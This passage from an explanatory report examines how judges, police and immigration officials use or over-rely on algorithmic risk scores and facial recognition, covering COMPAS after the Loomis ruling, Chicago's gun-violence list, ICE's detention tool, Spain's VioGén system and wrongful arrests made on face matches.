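The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. Bradley wrote that Loomis could check the 21 listed answers about his criminal history and dispute the resulting score, even though he could not see how the formula weighted them. The court also reasoned that a judge who considers a group-based score along with other evidence still sentences the defendant as an individual. It accepted the use of gender because men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both.

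The court restricted how judges may use the scores. Judges may consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, or setting the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

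These rules are hard to apply together. The court allows the score to influence a judge's decision about whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but not to determine whether the offender is incarcerated. When the choice is between probation and prison, a judge who decides that an offender cannot be supervised safely has, in effect, decided to incarcerate.

### Whether written warnings change decisions

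The court also ordered that any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and advise judges of five further points:

- Northpointe has treated the formula as a trade secret, so nobody outside the company can see how it weights the facts.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
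- The tool compares offenders with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- COMPAS was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Both sides of the debate could find support in the ruling. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by equivant (formerly Northpointe), presented the decision as affirming the use of COMPAS. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) emphasised the court's concerns and the new warnings.

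Loomis's pre-sentence report already warned against using the scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether to lock someone up, but the judge cited his score as a reason for refusing probation. Bradley expected the warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, and the case offers little support for this.

The Supreme Court answered that the judge knew the score's limits and had given it little or no weight. The judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. If that is right, COMPAS affected the explanation and not the outcome, as risk scores may have done for the bail judges Esthappan interviewed, who cited them to justify punitive decisions. But judges cannot easily know what they would have done without information they have already seen. If the score did influence the sentence, the existing warning failed to prevent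 it, and in either case the warning did not improve the decision.

Other evidence gives some reason to doubt that such warnings work. In the cockpit experiments Skitka reported, adding the word "Verify" to a computer's instructions did not reliably stop people from following false instructions. A COMPAS warning is harder to act on because a judge cannot recalculate a secret score, whereas a pilot can check another gauge. The warnings also do not indicate whether a score is likely to be too high or too low, or by how much.

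The warning about race is an example. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, analysed published COMPAS data and concluded that race causes higher scores rather than just correlating with them. They also found that common prediction models made the bias in the data worse. A judge who accepted this would have reason to discount some Black defendants' scores, but would still not know by how much. The Loomis court said that the warnings should be updated as research develops, but that it was not in a position to judge the studies' reliability itself.

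The duty to explain other factors may be easier to enforce than the warnings, because an appeal court can read the explanation. But nearly every case file contains a criminal record and a serious charge that a judge can cite. Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that there would have been no challenge if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. Judges who want to avoid an appeal may therefore learn to leave the score out of their reasons, whether or not it influenced them.

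## How police use risk scores and crime forecasts

Eric Loomis could challenge the use of COMPAS because the judge mentioned the score in open court. Police usually act on scores and forecasts long before any hearing, and the people affected may never find out. It is therefore harder to see when police depart from a tool's intended role than when judges do so at sentencing. To look for these departures, researchers have had to study arrest records and agency documents and spend years observing inside police departments.

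### Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

In 2013, Chicago's police department piloted the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their estimated risk of involvement in gun violence. The estimate relied on arrest networks, because people arrested alongside someone who later became a murder victim seemed to face a higher risk. The department sent 426 names to district commanders, who were supposed to arrange preventive help or a warning for the people listed.

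Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND in *Predictions Put into Practice*. They interviewed police leaders and observed management meetings, and found that commanders had received almost no practical direction on what to do with the people on the list. Headquarters gave the pilot little attention and rarely followed up. The list was meant for prevention, but nobody had worked out what that would involve.

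The researchers measured the list's effect with propensity score matching. They used recorded facts to estimate each person's chance of being listed, then compared listed people with unlisted people who had a similar estimated chance. Listed people were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The pilot had no detectable effect on homicides citywide, which is unsurprising because fewer than 1% of the people murdered over the following year were on the list.

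Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for shootings they were trying to solve. If so, those officers used a list of people to protect as a list of people to investigate. It is also possible that the listed people committed more shootings than the people they were matched with, because matching can only account for facts that the police recorded. The evaluation therefore supports the first explanation without proving it. The finding of no protective effect holds under either explanation.

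The Chicago police later revised the model and extended it to far more people. The city's inspector general reported in January 2020 that the police had stopped using it in November 2019. The inspector general also criticised the reliability of the scores and the training of officers who could see them.

### How US immigration officials changed their own tool

Chicago police officers apparently found a new use for a list that others had designed, while US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and detains people facing deportation, changed its own tool.

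ICE introduced its Risk Classification Assessment in 2012 and 2013. Koulish (2018) writes in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* that the tool allowed the agency to detain people who were truly dangerous and release others under supervision. An officer asks a newly arrested person dozens of questions, which can take half an hour or more. The software then makes a recommendation that the officer can accept or override, according to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*.

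Even with the tool, ICE detained 80% of the people it arrested in the 2013 fiscal year, according to the American Immigration Council's *ICE’s Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can’t Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* (2015). This was partly because officers cannot follow a recommendation to release someone whom a statute requires ICE to detain.

ICE also kept changing the formula. *The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, counted 19 versions, roughly one every three months. The data record whether officers and supervisors dissented from each recommendation, so the researchers could compare their dissent from one version to the next. They argue that officers' preferences and the algorithm adapted to each other over time, until it was hard to tell objective assessments from subjective ones.

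ICE removed the lenient options from its risk assessment tool in two steps. In 2015 it dropped the option to recommend bond, according to records that The Intercept (2020) described. On 5 June 2017 it removed the option to recommend release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the tool could then recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, told the news site Quartz that the change aligned the tool with a presidential order on immigration enforcement (statement reprinted in Defense One, 2018). The order had called for an end to "catch and release", according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*.

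ICE disputed that the software could now recommend only detention. A spokesperson said it could still make recommendations about bond and could leave the decision to a deportation officer, according to Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*. The claim about bond is hard to reconcile with the records The Intercept described. Officers could still override the tool, but a release now required someone to depart from its recommendation or decide without its support.

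This kind of edit can make an agreement rate meaningless. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 20 people out of 100 and detaining the other 80, and officers detain all 100. The agreement rate is 80%. If the agency then deletes the release option and the tool recommends detention for everyone, agreement rises to 100%, although officers are making the same decisions as before.

A government may legitimately decide to detain more people, but the output of ICE's algorithm still looks like a finding about the individual. Evans and Koulish were the first researchers to obtain the algorithm. *Manipulating Risk* (2020), their paper, concludes that political preferences drive its recommendations, although ICE presents them as based on flight risk and danger to the public. According to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, ICE went on to detain low-risk people in the New York City area as a blanket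 practice, so their risk assessments had no bearing on whether they went free.

### How VioGén rates the danger to women

Spain's VioGén system is the best-known case of police routinely accepting a risk score. VioGén rates the danger to women who report violence by a current or former partner. The Interior Ministry introduced it in 2007, and police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems.

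The ministry wanted a common method for deciding which women need protection most urgently, so that the decision would not depend on the experience of the officer on duty. An officer fills in a questionnaire (35 questions in the version introduced in 2019) on matters such as weapons, threats and the man's jealousy. The software adds up the answers, giving some more weight than others, and compares the total with cutoffs to assign a risk rating. The officer may raise the rating but not lower it.

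*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, gives the cutoffs for an earlier version. A total of up to 9.353 meant "unappreciated" risk, up to 21.886 low, up to 34.715 medium and up to 45.284 high. Anything above that was rated extreme. Police generally provided specific protection in cases rated medium or higher. At the end of 2021, 87% of active cases were rated "unappreciated" or low.

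VioGén's developers set the cutoffs partly to fit the resources available for protecting women. A "low" rating therefore partly means that other women have a stronger claim on scarce officers, which a victim or judge who reads the rating is unlikely to know. Eticas goes further, concluding that VioGén gives only as many extreme ratings as the police can afford, and that budget cuts therefore directly reduce a woman's chances of protection. The evidence does not fully support this. The share of active cases rated medium or higher more than doubled between 2015 and 2021, from 5.8% to 12.9%, which would be odd if the system were simply rationing protection.

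### What the 95% acceptance rate shows

Eticas reports that officers leave the automatic rating unchanged in 95% of cases, and concludes that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight. Eticas took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, which predates the 2019 questionnaire, and not from the audit's own research. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, gives about the same figure and attributes it to officials.

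As with bail recommendations, officers can agree with the software without relying on it, and VioGén's rules increase the acceptance rate further by letting officers raise a rating but not lower it. Suppose officers rated the risk to 1,000 women without the software, and their ratings matched the software's in 750 cases, were higher in 50 and were lower in 200. If they then used VioGén and followed their own judgment wherever the rules allowed, they would raise 50 ratings and accept the other 950. The acceptance rate would be 95%, even though no officer had chosen to defer to the software.

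A better measure is how often the accepted ratings were too low. According to ministry figures in The Star's report, about 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk (another translation of "unappreciated") and 14% of those it rated low reported further harm. Applied to the mix of ratings in 2021, those rates imply that about 95 women in every 1,000 cases were rated negligible or low and reported further harm. Officers who accept 95% of ratings raise only about 50 in every 1,000. So even if every increase had gone to one of these 95 women, officers would have missed nearly half of them.

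This calculation is rough because its three inputs come from different years. It also relies on hindsight, since most women with low ratings reported no further violence and an officer could not have known in advance which women would report more. Only reviewing individual cases can show whether a proper check would have led to a different rating.

In one such case, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack near Madrid in January 2022. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later, her husband killed her. Neighbours who had heard her screams and staff at her children's school who had noticed signs of trouble told the New York Times that the police never interviewed them. The police noted in a report that Hemid was tired during questioning and wanted to go home.

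The officers in this case may have made their mistake before the software produced a rating. VioGén depends on the officer's answers, so an officer who investigates too little enters poor information and then sees a reassuring result. A woman from southern Spain, whom the New York Times called Luz, repeatedly received low ratings because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell local officers everything. After she began working with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

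A low risk rating from the police can also influence a judge. In 2016, VioGén rated the risk to Stefany González Escarraman as negligible after her husband had punched and choked her. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record, and about a month later he killed her. Her family won a verdict against the state in 2020. *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, by Estévez Mendoza, discusses what appears to be the same verdict, a judgment of 30 September 2020 in which a Spanish national court ordered the Interior Ministry to pay compensation over a miscalculated risk.

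Other judges treat the rating as one piece of evidence among several. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, said she sometimes grants restraining orders to women with low ratings and sometimes sees no danger where the rating is medium or high, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

### Why officers rarely raise a rating

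Raising a risk rating gives the police more work. An extreme rating requires 24-hour protection, and the police must reassess a medium-risk case much sooner than a low-risk one. In some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims, according to a police union quoted in The Star. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic ratings when the pandemic increased their workload. An officer who doubts a low rating therefore has to consider that raising it will leave less time for other women.

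Blame may also matter, because a low VioGén rating could protect an officer from criticism, much as Albright argued that a lenient recommendation protects a bail judge. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on the system, told the New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". This explanation is plausible but untested. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC in 2025 that nobody had systematically studied how VioGén influences the police or the courts.

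### The ministry's defence and the quality of the audit

The Interior Ministry rejected the Eticas audit. Ministry sources told elDiario.es that the study lacked academic rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, when police had carried out more than five million assessments (*Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence*, 2022). They said VioGén supports the work of an expert officer. Juan José López-Ossorio, who leads the ministry's research on gender violence, asked the BBC how anyone could interpret the system without its data. But the ministry had refused to give Eticas the data after Eticas offered to do a free and confidential audit.

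Some of the criticism of VioGén is fair. Eticas examined 126 women whose partners or former partners killed them after an earlier police report. It did not have their VioGén ratings, so it used whether each woman had a protection order, which also reflects a judge's decision. It concluded that the system had systematically given lower ratings to women without children. Only 6 of the 21 childless women had an order, compared with 48 of the 100 women with children, but with so few women the difference could be due to chance. The interviews are more useful. Women described answering questions while in shock, and 35% never learned their rating.

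Deaths among women with low ratings are also weaker evidence against the tool than they first appear. The New York Times found ratings for 98 women who were later killed, and 55 of them (56%) had one of the two lowest ratings. But around 83% of all active cases had those ratings in 2024. These figures imply that women rated medium or higher were killed at nearly four times the rate of women rated lower, despite receiving more protection. The comparison is loose because the killings span many years, but it suggests that the ratings do help identify women in greater danger.

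The ministry's strongest claim is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. Spain had also passed a major law on violence against women in 2004 and expanded its services for victims, so this comparison cannot show how much the software contributed. *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (2024), an independent assessment, found that the ministry's claims fit the available data, but that the data were too limited for a rigorous evaluation.

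The same assessment found that VioGén identifies low-risk cases well and high-risk cases less well, because its designers accepted many false alarms to avoid leaving women unprotected. That is reasonable when a high rating leads to an extra patrol, but a false alarm would have different consequences if a judge automatically used the rating to restrict an accused man's liberty. The researchers found no sign that judges generally did this, but warned that it could become more common.

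### VioGén 2

The ministry began using a new version, VioGén 2, in October 2024, after a seven-month trial in police stations. It has new questions and recalibrated formulas, according to the Spanish Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025). The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) set new operating rules, which took effect on 30 June 2025. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that officials described the changes as a long-planned update.

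The rules abolish the "unappreciated" rating, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. According to the rules, the old label was hard to reconcile with later assaults, some of them serious. Officers must now reassess low-risk cases within 60 days if a court order is in force and within 90 days if not, compared with 30 days for medium risk. The change removes a misleading word, but a woman whose rating moves from "unappreciated" to "low" does not necessarily receive more protection.

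Several rules deal with poor information. Officers must try to check the victim's account against witnesses, relatives and documents, and keep "don't know" answers to a minimum. They have up to 72 hours to finalize the first assessment. The report to the judge lists every answer as well as the rating, so the judge can see which questions the police could not answer.

The rules also state that officers make the final decision, whether or not they agree with the software, and that VioGén 2 does not use machine learning. Yet officers can still only raise a rating, and they decide whether to do so after seeing it. Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI affects human decisions, had suggested to the New York Times that people should state their own decision first. The ministry could then also count how often officers changed their minds after seeing the software's rating, evidence that is now missing.

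The system remained in service in autumn 2026, according to the Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*.

### Officers who avoid the technology

VioGén is part of a procedure that officers must complete. Crime forecasts are easier to avoid because a patrol officer can drive somewhere else. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), by the sociologists Brayne and Christin, compares fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Between 2013 and 2018, Brayne interviewed Los Angeles police officers, rode along on patrols and observed their work, according to the Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020).

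Managers in both institutions gave similar justifications for predictive tools. Police officers and legal professionals both resented the tools, fearing that their skills would become less valuable and that they would be supervised more closely. For example, a manager can use a forecast to check whether an officer patrolled the recommended areas.

Staff resisted in two main ways. The first, which Brayne and Christin call foot-dragging, is using a tool as little or as slowly as possible without openly refusing. The second, data obfuscation, is withholding or obscuring the information that a system collects. Neither shows up clearly in official records, so a department that counts software licences or forecasts issued could report that it uses predictive policing while its patrols work much as they did before.

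*The uberization of policing* describes a similar struggle for control, in which police decide for themselves how far to trust and use predictions. A reluctant officer may be protecting a comfortable routine, or may have good reason to think the forecast only repeats what everyone on the shift already knows. Fieldwork is a good way to learn such reasons, but it cannot show whether acting on the ignored forecasts would have prevented any crime.

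These systems faced pressure from the public as well as from officers. In spring 2020, after years of local opposition and national criticism over racial bias, the Los Angeles police ended their decade-long use of PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will occur, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

Brayne and Christin's most important argument is that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation rather than removing it. Someone stopped by a patrol officer can at least challenge the officer's choice to stop them. Fewer people see an analyst choose which data to include or a manager set a cutoff. ICE's repeated edits to its formula fit this description, although ICE is a different kind of agency.

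### How Dutch analysts replaced the forecasts

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) gives the clearest account of hidden discretion. It draws on 31 months of observing the Dutch police introduce the Crime Anticipation System, which divides the map into 125-metre squares and predicts where crimes such as burglary are likely.

The police gave intelligence officers the job of translating the system's predictions for the managers who directed patrols. At first these officers just passed on the output. But managers wanted to know why a particular square was at risk, so the officers began looking for explanations in other police information. They could not see how the learning algorithm had reached its prediction, so a convincing explanation might have had nothing to do with the real calculation.

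The intelligence officers eventually became what the researchers call curators, choosing which predictions to pass on and replacing others with their own judgements. Managers could not tell the predictions from the judgements, because they understood the algorithm even less than the officers did. A patrol might therefore believe it was following a forecast when it was following a colleague's opinion.

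The intelligence officers may have chosen better than the algorithm, since they knew about local events missing from the data. The study did not measure whether their selections were more accurate or whether crime fell. Their role makes the system hard to evaluate, because if burglaries fell or rose after such patrols, the police could wrongly credit or blame the software for a decision that a person had made.

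### Experiments on selective adherence

An observer could see the Dutch intelligence officers replacing forecasts, but selective adherence is harder to spot. *'Just Like I Thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested for it in an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The researchers varied whether the recommendation matched the officers' intuitive professional judgement and whether it came with an explanation.

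Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition more than those that contradicted it. Explanations had no detectable effect on their trust. This is discouraging for designers who hope that explaining an unwelcome recommendation will lead officers to accept it, though a different kind of explanation might work better.

Officers who trust their own judgement may catch a faulty recommendation, as human oversight requires. But if their judgement is biased, they will reject the recommendations that could correct it and accept the ones that reinforce it. A department that looked only at the accepted recommendations might conclude that its officers worked well with the software.

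Following intuition is not always a bias, because it is reasonable to trust advice more when it fits what one already knows. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports a stricter test of whether people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a social group. Its three experiments in the Netherlands involved decisions outside policing. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow an algorithm more than a human expert giving the same advice. In the second, participants were more likely to follow negative advice about someone from a stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

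The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relying partly on an algorithm had wrongly accused thousands of families, many from ethnic minorities, of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. But they had no comparable group from before the scandal, so the difference could also reflect the participants' training or experience.

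## Facial recognition leads treated as identifications

The Dutch officers who tested a mock-up of a predictive policing system could compare its advice with their own intuition. A detective with a blurred picture of an unknown thief usually has no idea who it is, and so has little to check a face match against. This makes the rule that a match is only a lead more important, but many American police departments have arrested people on a match alone. Some of those arrests are the clearest cases of over-reliance by police.

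### From probe image to arrest

The New York City Police Department's policy *Facial Recognition* (2026), updated on 4 February 2026, describes each step of a search. A detective submits a case number and a picture of the unknown suspect, called the probe image. A trained analyst, called a "facial recognition investigator", confirms that the search has an authorised purpose and chooses the image to use. The analyst may brighten, crop or rotate the image but may not alter the face.

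The software compares the probe image with the department's arrest and parole photographs and returns candidates. The analyst compares each candidate with the probe by eye, looking at features such as ears, hairline and scars. The detective runs a background check, other analysts review the analyst's choice, and a supervisor approves or rejects it. If the supervisor approves, the detective receives a report with a notice that the match alone does not justify an arrest or a warrant.

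The detective must then find corroborating evidence that amounts to probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American police need for an arrest. Some detectives next show a witness a photo line-up, in which the suspect's picture appears among pictures of other people. To get an arrest warrant, the detective must present the evidence to a judge.

British practice is similar. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, police compare the probe image with a national database of more than 16.5 million facial records. The software lists the most similar images, and an operator verifies any match before passing it to the investigating officer. That officer should weigh it with all the other evidence, according to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a government factsheet. British police class the result as intelligence about where to look, not as evidence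 of who committed the crime.

Both procedures divide the checking between several people, and each may assume that someone else will catch a mistake. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a Detroit case in which a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of possible matches for a man who had stolen watches. The examiner later testified to having "loved" the pattern of Williams's facial hair and the thickness of his lips. Detroit police arrested Williams partly because of this choice, but he was the wrong man. A state police spokesperson said the agency relies on investigators to corroborate its leads. The investigators may have felt less need to do so because a trained examiner had already chosen Williams.

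### How often a candidate is the right person

An invented example shows why the checking matters even when the software is very accurate. Suppose police search a database of one million faces, and each comparison with a wrong face has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a match. A million such comparisons will produce one false candidate on average. Suppose also that the culprit is in the database half the time, and that the software finds the culprit in 90% of those searches. The average search then produces 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 true candidates, and the share of candidates who are the right person is

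0.45 / (0.45 + 1) ≈ 31%.

In 100 searches, police would receive about 145 candidates, of whom 100 would have had nothing to do with the crime.

The share falls quickly as the database grows. The table keeps the same invented error rates and changes only the number of faces.

| Faces in the database | False candidates per search | True candidates per search | Share of candidates who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
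| 250,000 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 64% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.45 | 31% |
| 16.5 million | 16.5 | 0.45 | 3% |

The smallest database is about the size of the mugshot collection that police in St. Louis search, and the largest is about the size of the UK's. A bigger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but even if the largest one always did, only about 5% of its candidates would be right. Police can require a closer resemblance before a face counts as a match, but they will then miss more culprits.

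Facial recognition's error rates in police use are unknown. The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the Post that nobody has independently tested it under the conditions in which police normally use it. Federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as they misidentified white men.

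The example also shows why the share of searches that return a match is a poor measure of success. A search has about a 37% chance of returning no false candidate and a 55% chance of missing the culprit, so about 20% of searches return nobody. The other 80% return at least one candidate, but only 45% of all searches return the culprit. UK police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. Most of the candidates in those searches could still have been wrong.

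In Scotland, by contrast, almost 98% of searches produced no match or intelligence lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. The Scottish figure may count only candidates that a person judged useful, while the UK figure seems to count anything the software returned.

Analysts are supposed to remove the false candidates. In the million-face example, if they kept every true candidate and rejected half of the false ones, the share of correct candidates would rise from 31% to 47%. If they rejected nine in ten, it would rise to 82%. But the software returns the most similar faces in the database, which are the hardest for a person to reject. Clare Garvie, a researcher who trains defence lawyers on the subject, told the Post that people are not particularly good at telling apart two unfamiliar faces that look alike.

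The order of the list can also mislead the analyst. In a 2012 study that the Post cites as an example of automation bias, fingerprint examiners were more likely to wrongly match a print when the computer listed it first.

### Why a line-up adds little

If a witness picks the software's candidate from a line-up, the software match and the witness's identification both depend on the same resemblance, though they appear in the case file to be two pieces of evidence that agree. The software chose this person because the face looks like the culprit's, and a witness who remembers the culprit accurately will notice the same likeness, whether or not the person is guilty. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told the Post that police may in effect "trick" the witness by using such a suspect.

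The value of a witness's choice depends on how much more often witnesses pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one. In terms of odds,

odds of guilt after the choice = odds before × P(pick if guilty) / P(pick if innocent).

A candidate with a 31% chance of being the culprit has odds of 0.45 to 1. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent suspect with no special resemblance to the culprit 10% of the time. Being picked multiplies the candidate's odds by six, raising the chance of guilt from 31% to 73%. But if an innocent suspect would be a lookalike whom witnesses pick 50% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.2, raising the chance to 35%.

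These percentages are invented, but the problem does not depend on the exact figures. Evidence unrelated to the face is much more useful, because an innocent lookalike is no more likely than any other innocent person to have left a fingerprint at the scene. A witness can also add new evidence by recognising something the picture did not capture, such as a voice.

In late 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform in the St. Louis area, leaving him with a brain injury. Months later, a detective searched a mugshot database using a blurred image of one attacker, his face partly hidden by a hood and surgical mask. The facial recognition software returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent link to the scene. Under St. Louis's policy, such results were considered "nonscientific" and were not to be the sole basis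 for any decision.

In August 2021, officers showed Feldman photographs of six men. Feldman said he remembered very little, put Gatlin's picture in the discard pile and pointed to another man. The officers did not immediately accept this choice. Feldman then brought Gatlin's picture back, unsure which of the two men it was, and a detective encouraged him to imagine both in a stocking cap. When Feldman picked Gatlin, the detective said "Okay!" and told him to sign.

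The line-up identification was the only evidence police had when they filed a complaint against Gatlin. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024 a judge watched the officers' video of the line-up and immediately barred the identification from court. At the hearing, the lead detective agreed that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following month. A spokeswoman for the St. Louis County police told the Post that the agency trains officers to find independent evidence and requires supervisors to review such cases.

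### How widely police skip the check

The Post found Gatlin's case while investigating how police across the United States use face matches. It identified 75 departments that use the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which a match had led to an arrest. Records from 17 of those departments had too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Among the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the department's own policy.

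Of the 23 departments, 15 (about 65%) had made at least one arrest based on a facial recognition match without other evidence. The departments were not a random sample. They had kept detailed records and agreed to share them, so they may be more careful than most. The investigation is therefore good evidence that the practice is common among departments, but it does not show what share of arrests were made this way.

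The wording of police reports suggests that some officers misunderstood what the software had given them. One report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Another described police using the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief. An officer who treats a possible match as an identification will see little reason to look for more evidence.

Some departments denied arresting people on a match alone but provided no documents to support this. Others argued that officers can judge for themselves whether two photographs show the same person. In Florence, Kentucky, police had arrested people without independent corroboration in four cases. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended letting officers "use common sense and available methods". One case ended in a guilty plea to theft, and the other three were pending when the Post published its findings. Officers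 who act on an uncorroborated match have no good way of knowing whether it is right.

Federal investigators of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 treated face matches as leads, as intended, and backed them up with other evidence, including phone location data and social media posts. The investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. But the investigators had far more resources than a local detective has for a shoplifting case.

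### Wrongful arrests after a face match

The Post counted at least eight people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a face match, including Gatlin and Robert Williams. All eight cases were dismissed. The Post judged that basic police work would probably have cleared most of the eight before their arrest.

In 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery based on a facial recognition match. Detectives already had better evidence, DNA and fingerprints from the scene, which clearly pointed to someone else. The town later paid Parks $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

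In Maryland, Alonzo Sawyer went to jail in 2022 for an assault on a bus driver. He said he was at his sister-in-law's house at the time. Police had asked a probation officer who knew Sawyer to confirm the facial recognition match. According to the Post, they pressured the officer into confirming it, which undermined the usual advantage of a witness who knows the suspect over a stranger. After Sawyer's wife confronted the officer, the officer apologised and withdrew the statement. The local state's attorney told the Post that police should never have arrested Sawyer.

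A correct match can also lead to a wrongful arrest. In July 2024, Miami police ran an image from a bank's security camera through facial recognition software, which correctly identified Jason Vernau. They accused him of cashing a fraudulent cheque for $36,000. Vernau had cashed a legitimate cheque for $1,500 at the same branch on the same day, and the bank had given police the wrong clip. His lawyer said the detectives never checked his accounts or the time of the transaction. Vernau spent three days in jail. The Miami police said they had opened an internal investigation.

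More accurate software would not have helped Vernau. A face match can show at most that a person appears in an image, and police still need evidence that the person committed the crime.

Seven of the eight people were Black. This fits the test results showing that some programs misidentify Black people more often, but eight cases are too few to separate that cause from others. Mugshot databases contain only people police have arrested, so groups that police arrest more often are more exposed to false matches.

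In a more recent case, a Tennessee woman spent 108 days in jail because of a face match by police in Fargo, North Dakota, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). The city now faces a lawsuit over an arrest linked to a face match.

### The federal ruling in Osorio's case

An important ruling on such arrests arose from a case in Florence, where the local prosecutor had defended officers' judgement. Police there arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

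On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer denied wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a breach of clearly established law. Such a breach is needed to overcome qualified immunity, which protects American officials from many lawsuits. Meredith held that the immunity did not protect Kilmer at this stage.

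The ruling turns what had been an internal police rule into a possible basis for damages. Osorio's complaint cites the Florence department's own policy, which treats a match only as a lead. Violating a department's policy does not usually give the arrested person a claim in federal court, but violating the Constitution can. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss normally takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so nobody has yet proved how Kilmer reached his conclusion. The ruling also does not bind other courts, because it comes from a district court.

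Meredith also found "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had given "a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. A judge reviewing a warrant application can stop a weak case only if the detective explains where the suspect's name came from. The complaint against Gatlin in St. Louis said only that he "has been identified" in an assault caught on video. The Post found the same vagueness in many of the cases it reviewed.

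A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Such a law could address this problem more directly than lawsuits, which come only after someone has been jailed and usually need a lawyer willing to investigate the case.

### What British inspectors found

In the UK, the evidence comes mainly from inspections rather than lawsuits. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) examines police forces in England and Wales. *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (Biometric Update, 2025) reports that in 2025 HMICFRS urged forces to "fully exploit" searches of stored images and recommended running one before closing any investigation. Police had already run more than 250,000 searches in 2024.

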